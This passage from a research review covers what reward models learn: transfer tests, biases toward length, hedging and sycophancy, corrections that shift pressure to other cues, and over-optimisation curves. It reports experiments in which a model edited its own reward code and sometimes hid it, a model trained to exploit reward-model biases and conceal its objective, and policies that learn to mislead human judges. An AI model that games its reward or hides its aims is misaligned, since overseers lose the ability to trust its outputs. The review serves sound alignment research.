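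Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpful replies and three about harmless ones. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset's training labels and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model only on the small model's labels and, for comparison, another large model on the original labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama reward models got right on two of the helpfulness datasets. Guessing would get 50% right.

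| Training data for the large model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, human labels | 79.3 | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer3, small model's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 |
| Anthropic Helpful, human labels | 67.8 | 72.6 |

With the small model's labels, the large model did well on HelpSteer3 and only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. It would be natural to blame the labels, but they explain the smaller part of the problem. A reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful got 18 points more on that dataset. Le and colleagues divide such a gap into two parts:

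gap = (target-trained model − source-trained model, both with original labels) + (source-trained model with original labels − source-trained model with the small model's labels)

Here the first part is 72.6 − 61.0, or about 12 points, and the second is 61.0 − 54.4, or about 7. Averaged over all pairs of datasets, the first part is 5.2 points and the second is 1.2. Better labels from the same source would therefore have removed less than a fifth of the average gap.

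These models had learned something general, since they nearly always beat guessing on the new dataset. They had also learned something particular to their own. Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset was replacing broadly useful features from pretraining with narrower ones. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model for moving its internal activations away from those of the pretrained model:

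total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the activations

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and also improved accuracy on HelpSteer3. On average, it cut the loss due to the small model's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. This fits the suspicion, but ANCHOR did not remove the 5.2-point loss that remained with human labels. It also did not help everywhere. When the larger Qwen model was trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 56.8%, below the 59.4% of the small model that supplied its labels.

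Part of the remaining gap may reflect reasonable disagreement among the people and models behind the datasets about what is helpful, rather than a failure to learn. HelpSteer3 contains long prompts and replies, with graded preferences from several annotators. In Anthropic Helpful, people chose the better of two replies, and the preferred replies average 56 tokens (short pieces of text), against 389 in HelpSteer3. The preferences in UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, replies and standards all changed together, so their results do not identify a cause. A simple preference for longer replies is unlikely to explain the helpfulness results, because the preferred reply was the longer one in only 56% to 59% of pairs in all three datasets.

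Weak-to-strong training is related to another kind of transfer, from easy problems to hard ones. Raters can check answers to easy problems but make more mistakes as the problems get harder. A model that had learned to solve the problems should keep giving correct answers, whereas one that had learned to predict approval should start giving answers that only look correct. An experimenter would need the true answers to the hard problems to see the difference. Le and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these two models, because they varied the quality of the labels, not the difficulty of the problems, and measured success against another set of ratings.

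### Replies that suit the request

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models recognize that users asking the same question can want different answers. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four replies that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then rewrote the question in four ways, so that each version called for a different reply. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one version asked for a precise legal definition, which called for a terse, formal reply. Another asked for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop, which called for a casual, wordy one.

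This design detects a reward model whose preferences don't change with the request. If it always gives the highest score to the same reply, it will be right for exactly one of the four requests, or 25%. It will get half of the pairwise comparisons right, because each pair of replies appears once in each direction. The best of 24 reward models chose the right reply out of four 49.3% of the time, and the best score on pairs was 70.0%. Two language models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models, chose the right reply out of four only about 30% of the time.

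So the best reward models adapted to the request, but not reliably. Zhou and Li also reworded each request without changing its meaning and checked whether the ranking of all four replies stayed the same. The ranking held 58% of the time for the model that scored best on pairs, but only 16% of the time for the large language model that scored best on choosing among four, which gave its answer as a written ranking. This measure is rather strict, since swapping two unsuitable replies counts as a failure even if the right reply stays on top.

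Language models wrote both the requests and the replies, all in English, and people checked only a sample. The test concerns preferences that the request makes fairly clear. A high score would show that a reward model can match a reply to what a user asks for, which is part of being helpful, but not that it can recognise a false statement the user would like to hear.

### Approval-seeking can transfer too

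Suppose a summariser has learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries that people like complete coverage, fluent sentences and concrete details. News readers like the same things, so the summariser will do well on news even if it has learned only what raters approve of. The same applies when the language or the raters change. This sort of transfer may even be easy if the model already learned roughly what people like during pretraining.

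Good transfer is therefore evidence that the model did not memorise narrow habits, but it is not evidence against the model having learned to predict approval. The learner that modelled the rater in the invented example at the start passed the transfer test.

Two experiments by Anthropic show that an undesirable lesson can spread in the same way. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, beginning with simple sycophancy, and then gave it an opportunity to edit the code that calculated its own reward. Training had never rewarded such edits, but the model sometimes made them and in some cases hid what it had done.

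A reader who commented on *Sycophancy to subterfuge* examined the samples counted as tampering and found most of them much more innocent than "tampering" suggests. The file that calculated the reward contained only a function that always returned −10. The model typically noticed, correctly, that this looked wrong, and it usually didn't try to deceive anyone. The reader thought it was doing its best with a confusing task in a very artificial situation. This objection matters more for how often the behaviour occurs than for whether it can occur, but editing a file that seems broken is still poor evidence that a model wants more reward.

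Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a cleaner test of whether approval-seeking generalises in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to act on some of them and to hide that it was doing so. *Diff Mining* (2026), which used the same model to test a method for detecting hidden objectives, gives some examples of these supposed biases. One was that reward models score recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even where it is completely out of place. Another was that they penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin.

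According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model learned about 52 biases from invented documents such as articles and chats. Later training covered only 47 of them. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on the other five. But the researchers report in their own post on the paper that the model also did things that it believed reward models would rate highly but that training had never reinforced. The notes also describe a test in which the researchers used the prompt to tell the model about new biases. The model followed these more when they concerned reward models than when similar biases concerned something else.

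This is strong evidence that a language model can learn to seek approval as a general aim. The model combined what it had read about reward models with a tendency to produce what they score highly, and this led to new behaviour. Unlike in the tests with news summaries, approval and the task call for different actions here, because a cook who understood the task would leave the chocolate out.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this result. The researchers described the biases explicitly and then rewarded the model for exploiting nearly all of them. In ordinary RLHF, most of what raters reward is good, and no one gives the model a list of the raters' weaknesses, although pretraining text does discuss some real ones. The model also learned to please reward models, which may differ from learning to please people. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025),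 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released their own version of the model for outside study, but they trained it in the same deliberate way, so it has the same limits.

### Tests that separate approval from the task

The table below shows what each kind of learner would do. The first column describes a model that has picked up fixed habits from its training data.

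| Test | Fixed habits | Prediction of approval | Knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries that people rate | May fail | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Zhou and Li's four replies | Right about 25% of the time | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Unrewarded biases from Marks and colleagues | Does not show them | Shows them | Does not show them |
| Questions about popular misconceptions | Depends on the habits | Repeats any misconception that raters share | Answers correctly |

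Ouyang and colleagues ran a test of the last kind on InstructGPT, a model with ordinary training. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because they believe something false. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without being specially instructed to be truthful. A model that had learned to repeat whatever most people believe should not have improved like this. The smallest version was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

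However, InstructGPT's raters may not have shared the misconceptions. They were told to consider truthfulness, and a careful rater who doubts a claim can look it up. A model that predicted such raters' approval would also give truthful answers. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and described several before saying that no hard scientific evidence supported any. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. If so, adding more would help, but only if the raters noticed that the premises were false.

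## Tests that change a surface feature and keep the substance

New topics and new users change many features of a text at once, so when a model fails on them, it is rarely clear which feature was responsible. Tests that change one surface feature are more precise, because they make a reply longer, more hesitant or more agreeable without changing its answer.

### Why an edit is better evidence than a correlation

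Sharma and colleagues' evidence that raters reward agreement was correlational, so raters could have been rewarding some other quality of the agreeable replies. Comparing a reply with an edited version avoids this problem because, if the edit works, the two differ in only one quality and match on all the others, even those nobody thought to measure.

A model also doesn't necessarily learn to use a correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither classifier relied on this pattern. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six, although both were trained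 on the same data.

An edit meant to change only a surface feature can accidentally change the substance too. For example, a longer version of an answer may include a useful explanation or a new mistake. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model write the edits and another check them, but an audit of 100 accepted edits found six that had changed the correct label.

An edited text also picks up the style of the model that rewrote it, which may affect a reward model's score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RATE, which addresses this by rewriting twice. A language model lengthens the reply and then shortens the lengthened version, and the experimenter compares the two rewrites. The same model wrote both, so the effects of its style should mostly cancel out.

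### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five public reward models. Four were recent and close to the best available. The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023.

One test for length bias used three solutions to each of a set of school maths problems: a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would rate both correct versions above the wrong one equally often.

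The test for bias against hedging added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated without hedging. The test for sycophancy had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing.

| Reward model | Chooses correct solution at normal length | Chooses correct solution when padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
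|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, and its apparent skill with padded ones came from a preference for length. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and seem to have overcorrected. Part of the drop could be legitimate, because padding does make a solution slightly worse and the small language model that wrote the padded versions may have introduced errors. But AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points, which is a large drop for added explanation.

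An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found the more familiar bias toward longer, more elaborately formatted replies. It paired correct replies with subtly wrong ones and varied the length and formatting of both. When the wrong reply had the more elaborate style, leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. The newer results suggest that developers have reversed the length bias more than they have removed it.

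The bias against hedging was large and consistent. On multiple-choice maths questions, the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. Training a policy on such a reward would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

### Which biases a simple correction removes

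Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations over examples with the feature, did the same for matched examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. They then removed the component along that direction from each activation before the model calculated its score.

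The correction worked well for hedging. The penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to within four points of zero in all five models. The corrected models still tended to prefer the direct version of an answer on questions they could answer, and the hedged version on questions they got wrong, so the correction had not simply made them favor hedging everywhere.

It also reduced the length bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's 25-point gap between normal and padded solutions shrank to about 6, though Skywork-Llama-8B's smaller gap barely changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell by less than a point.

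Fein and colleagues also class position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list, as correctable, but the correction did not work consistently across models. On maths questions, it cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions A to D from 27.7 points to 4.3, but cut Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0 and did not reduce Skywork-Llama-8B's.

The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. On one set of questions, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model could not answer alone, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, it made AllenAI-Llama-8B agree more often with wrong suggestions and much less often with correct ones. This would be expected if the model represents agreement in general and has no separate representation of undue agreement.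 Treating agreement as a good sign is also partly justified, because the raters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data often rewarded it appropriately.

The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to text resembling the output of particular language models. This evidence is weaker because it is a correlation, and the text was not edited to separate style from quality. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

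### Planting a cue during training

Tests on finished reward models show that a bias exists, but not how training produced it. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted cues and then observed their effect during reinforcement learning.

They trained a model that reads both images and text to rate the quality of distorted photographs. People had already rated each photograph, and the model earned reward when its score came close to their average. Li and colleagues added one of four cues to the prompt:

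- an arbitrary letter, A or B
- a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source
- a "preliminary rating" of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence repeated eight times or once

In one version of the training, the cue matched the human ratings on about 90% of the images. For example, good photographs usually came with the letter A and bad ones with B. In the control version, Li and colleagues shuffled the same cues among the images so that the cues didn't predict the ratings. They then tested each model with the cue matching the ratings, with the cue reversed, and with the cue removed. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

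| Cue | Trained on matching cues, tested with the cue matching | The same model, cue reversed | The same model, cue removed | Control model, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 0.817 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.825 |

When the cues still matched the images, the models trained on matching cues scored higher than the controls, which scored between 0.814 and 0.823. Reversing the cue showed that this advantage came from the prompt, so a test with only matching cues would have made the models look better at judging photographs than they were. When the two cues that stated quality directly were reversed, the models trained on them lost all ability to rank the images. The models trained on matching cues also did worse than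 the controls when the cue was absent, so they seem to have learned less about the photographs themselves.

Li and colleagues measure this reliance by comparing the trained model's advantage over the control in the two conditions:

reliance = (trained − control, cue matching) − (trained − control, cue reversed)

For the repeated sentence, this difference is (0.891 − 0.822) − (0.594 − 0.825), or 0.30. It is about 0.90 for the source and the preliminary rating and 0.05 for the letters. A real improvement in judging images would persist after the reversal, so the difference would be near zero.

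The control matters because the original model already followed some of these cues. Before any training, reversing the preliminary ratings took its correlation from 0.823 to −0.315. The model trained on matching ratings looks slightly more robust than the original, but the control shows that the same amount of training on the same images could have removed the dependence almost completely. The control models were also given the same extra text and were unaffected, which rules out the explanation that the text was merely confusing.

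Depending on the data, training strengthened or removed the model's existing dependence on one cue, and it created a new dependence on another. Changing the preliminary rating from 1.50 to 4.50 raised the original model's score for the same image by 0.82 points. Training on matching cues increased this effect to 1.37 points, while training on shuffled cues reduced it to 0.01. Repeating a neutral sentence had almost no effect on the original model's scores (−0.03), but raised them by 0.59 points after training on matching cues.

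The repeated sentence is also the better example of an approval cue, because repetition in a prompt is no reason to rate a photograph higher or lower. A note about an image's likely quality is relevant evidence, and it was right nine times out of ten in training, so using it is reasonable. However, few cues in ordinary preference data match the ratings this closely, and the reward here came directly from stored averages of human ratings, without a reward model.

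### How penalising one cue can strengthen another

When developers find that a reward model likes a cue, the obvious remedy is to subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can push training towards a different cue. Suppose a reward model gives points for quality but also for length and for a confident tone:

| Reply | Points for quality | Points for length | Points for confidence | Total | Total without length |
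|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cautious and correct | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Short, confident and mistaken | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In this invented example, the biases toward length and confidence happened to offset each other, because a cautious reply is longer. Without the points for length, nothing offsets the points for confidence, and a policy that used to write the correct reply now writes the mistaken one.

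Lamparth and colleagues found something similar in a real training run. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the reply. With the strongest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes.

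It is less certain that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter replies may leave out steps that help a model find the answer. The length penalty was also heavy, at 8 points for every 100 tokens. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success, because replies got shorter and multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

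The paper also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of replies can reliably detect this, even if the test includes each reply's true quality. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the language model that starts training. Depending on that model, the correction can improve or reduce quality, with or without a shift towards another cue. The test set gives identical results each time, because training favours replies that the test set may hardly contain. Tien and colleagues' robots failed for a related reason.

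A length correction published by Huang and colleagues shows how a fixed test can mislead. The correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the replies in one test. But a policy chooses among replies to the same prompt, and when replies to the same prompt were compared, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. In three of the models, this bias was larger than the original one.

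Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found too little reported evidence to rule out substitution for any of them. For twelve, the published results showed that quality improved after training or selection but did not cover what happened to other cues. The review found that quality fell in at least one setting for five others. One of these is the method of Fein and colleagues, which comes from largely the same research group as the review and improved results for four of five reward models.

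Cues are also linked in ways that are hard to predict. In 14,375 replies to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy, though sycophancy did not change reliably in the training run.

### Rewarding relevance and separating causes

Some newer methods try to avoid penalising cues one by one. Lu and colleagues reward replies for addressing the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the reply alone, using four different replies to each prompt. The replies share the prompt's subject but differ in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject. In theory, the reward model then learns

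new reward = ordinary reward − k × reconstruction error

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the general test, this raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. A simpler method called RRM, which adds training pairs designed to break the link between cues and quality, reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did slightly better (75.5% against 74.5%), so most of the gain doesn't depend on measuring relevance.

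In the rewriting tests, the ordinary reward model chose between lengthened and shortened versions of the same reply and favoured one kind about 75% of the time, while the new model was close to evenly split. The new model preferred a reply that stayed on topic to one that drifted off it in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. When each model picked the best of eight replies, however, both had an overall win rate of 41%. The new model's picks were slightly shorter, and its win rate was 1.6 points higher after adjusting for length.

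Relevance is also a limited substitute for quality. The decoder distinguished original replies from padded or flattering rewrites with 87.7% accuracy, but it did no better than chance at identifying which of two replies people had preferred. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may favour a relevant but false reply. Refusing a dangerous request can look irrelevant, and accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in the smaller one.

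Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal representation into two parts. Only the part meant to hold the causes of human preference can affect the score. A second network tries to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that lets it succeed. The researchers report better accuracy on maths and dialogue, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

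It isn't obvious why splitting a reward model's representation into a part that determines the score and a part that must not predict preferences would remove a cue that raters consistently reward. If length predicts their choices, training pushes length out of the second part, and it could end up in the first. Limiting how much information the first part can hold may discourage weak cues. But a new architecture can't separate a cue from the task if the two always occur together in the comparisons.

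### Finding cues automatically

All these methods require someone to suspect the right cues, at least when testing the result. Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs, such as one that counts list items. The researchers then use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

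An analysis of the preference pairs in RewardBench 2 found that length and formatting distinguished the rejected replies in the part that tests whether replies stay focused. Headings helped predict which reply was preferred in the factual part, and a teacherly opening did so in mathematics. Length was somewhat predictive even among replies meant to be equally good. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up when tested.

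The search also found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the preferred response in the safety part. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this pattern may be part of the task. No statistical test can determine whether it is, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model uses the patterns. Their results suggest caution about using RewardBench 2 to check that a correction has done no harm, as Fein and colleagues did. If the benchmark itself contains cues, a better reward model could score lower on it.

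### Why preferences can survive paraphrase

Changing surface features had little effect in at least one test. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of replies, one written to meet a particular user's needs and the other written to neglect them. The same language model wrote both, and human judges rated both as generally good. To check whether reward models were relying on style, the researchers had another language model paraphrase every reply, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

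This is good evidence that the models were not depending on exact wording. A further test is less reassuring than Ma and colleagues suggest. They trained simple classifiers to identify the better reply from style alone, using either the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" or measures such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, so Ma and colleagues conclude that style cannot reliably identify the better reply. But the reward models scored only 60% to 68% in the paraphrase test. A model could therefore have done about as well by using style, though the similar scores don't show that the reward models did so, because the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs.

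Both studies tested Skywork-Llama-8B, so the contrast with Fein and colleagues does not come from using different reward models. Paraphrasing changed the model's accuracy from 62.0% to 62.8%, while hedging the correct answers lowered it by 27 points.

A more likely explanation is that paraphrasing changes both replies in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and subtracts 3 for hedging. It will score the correct reply higher if both replies are direct or both are hedged, but it will score the wrong reply higher if only the correct one is hedged. Rewording both replies without adding or removing hedges would never reveal the penalty. Fein and colleagues changed only the correct reply, so that the surface feature favored the wrong one.

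Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual choices change, as it would if paraphrasing turned a tenth of the choices from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The paraphrases were also meant to preserve content, so they probably changed length and stated confidence very little, and those features had large effects in the other tests.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. These reward models respond to what a reply says, which is why they hold up when replies are reworded, but they also respond to its length and confidence. A model prefers the worse reply when length or confidence favours that reply and the model detects only a small difference in substance. Reinforcement learning can produce many such cases because it searches for the replies that score highest.

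## Experiments that train for approval and then measure correctness

The most direct test of what a reward teaches is to train a policy on it and measure something the reward leaves out. If the score and the policy's true quality rise together, the reward reflects enough of the task to be useful, but if the score keeps rising after quality stops improving, the policy has learned some other way to earn reward.

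Training on human feedback can go wrong in two ways. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model that people would notice, which raises the reward model's score but not people's approval. It can also exploit mistakes that people make when they judge answers, so their approval rises even though the answers are no more correct. An experiment can detect this second problem only if it measures approval and correctness separately.

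### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means training a model so hard on a learned reward that the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it takes far more judgements than most researchers can buy, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold standard" picked the better reply in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on most of these choices, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the scores the gold standard gave the language model's replies.

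They used both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new policy's replies. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in the gold standard's score closely followed two formulas:

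best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. The table shows results from the best-of-N formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from (N) | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

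Picking the best of 22,000 replies is then about as good as picking the best of 6, although the small reward model scores the pick from 22,000 much higher. The peak gain is α²/4β, so halving β doubles it. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

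Random error in the reward model would not produce the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of real quality on average, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. So a widening gap between score and quality may come only from noise, while a fall in quality suggests that the reward model learned a cue that works only within a certain range.

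The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not help, because it just stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though this may depend on the training settings. Fresh feedback looks more promising. If α and β stay constant, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it is consistent with the Atari experiments, where agents persistently exploited their reward models only after feedback had stopped.

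Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters, so their experiment measures how far a small model's score departs from that reward model's score, not whether the reward model's score is correct. They acknowledge that human raters may choose replies that only appear to do what the raters want, and that their experiment does not capture this.

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

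### More data and other shapes

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Letting the policy move further therefore helps only if there is enough data to support it, and the data needed grows exponentially with the distance.

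Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of each reply is drawn independently from a bell curve. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fits the smallest reward model's results about as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They did not test human preferences or policies trained with reinforcement learning.

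*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis in which quality can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. By the covariance theorem, the pattern depends on whether the highest-scoring replies are good.

Two experiments show how much the score a model is trained to raise can differ from an independent score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions and rewarded it using rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. The model's independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score it was trained to raise climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

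The decline came much sooner in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model to answer legal questions. Accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01. Limiting how far the policy could drift would therefore have given little protection. After full training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, while the answers had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The rewards in these two experiments do not necessarily reflect human ratings, so the results are evidence about optimising an imperfect score, not about what models learn from raters.

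Overall success can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common, as *CriticHack* (2026) found when it trained simulated robots on a learned visual reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several cues as well as quality in the trained policy's own replies. They prove that these measurements can distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the pressure to another cue.

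### How much a reward for length achieves

A policy may really improve even if its reward model hasn't learned to measure quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Long Way to Go* with three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which uses votes on technical answers; and RLCD, whose preferences were generated automatically.

On WebGPT, only 2% of the total rise in reward remained when replies from before and after RLHF were compared at similar lengths. The other 98% came from writing longer answers, which grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230.

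They then replaced the reward model with a rule that ignored what the reply said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Language models, used in place of human raters, compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Dataset | Rise in reward unrelated to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 original replies |
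|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training with the length rule reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The simulated raters may have liked long replies, but that does not fully explain the result, because training must have changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the original model averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary one, while replies from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time.

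Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model reached the length target by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the WebGPT replies were longer but won only 53% of the time. This fits the view that feedback often selects behaviour a model already has. Rewarding length didn't teach the model what makes an answer good, but it may have brought out a more informative way of writing.

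The WebGPT reward model's scores also seemed to reflect little about the quality of answers. They matched human choices 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer replies were no more likely to be preferred, the match rate fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Later work shows that newer models can improve without writing more. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescaled the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8. Arena-Hard relies on a language model's preferences, so it still measures approval. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides some evidence about ability,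 since policies trained with its length-corrected reward model kept or improved their results on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

### Judges who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval separately from correctness on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program was correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem.

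For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

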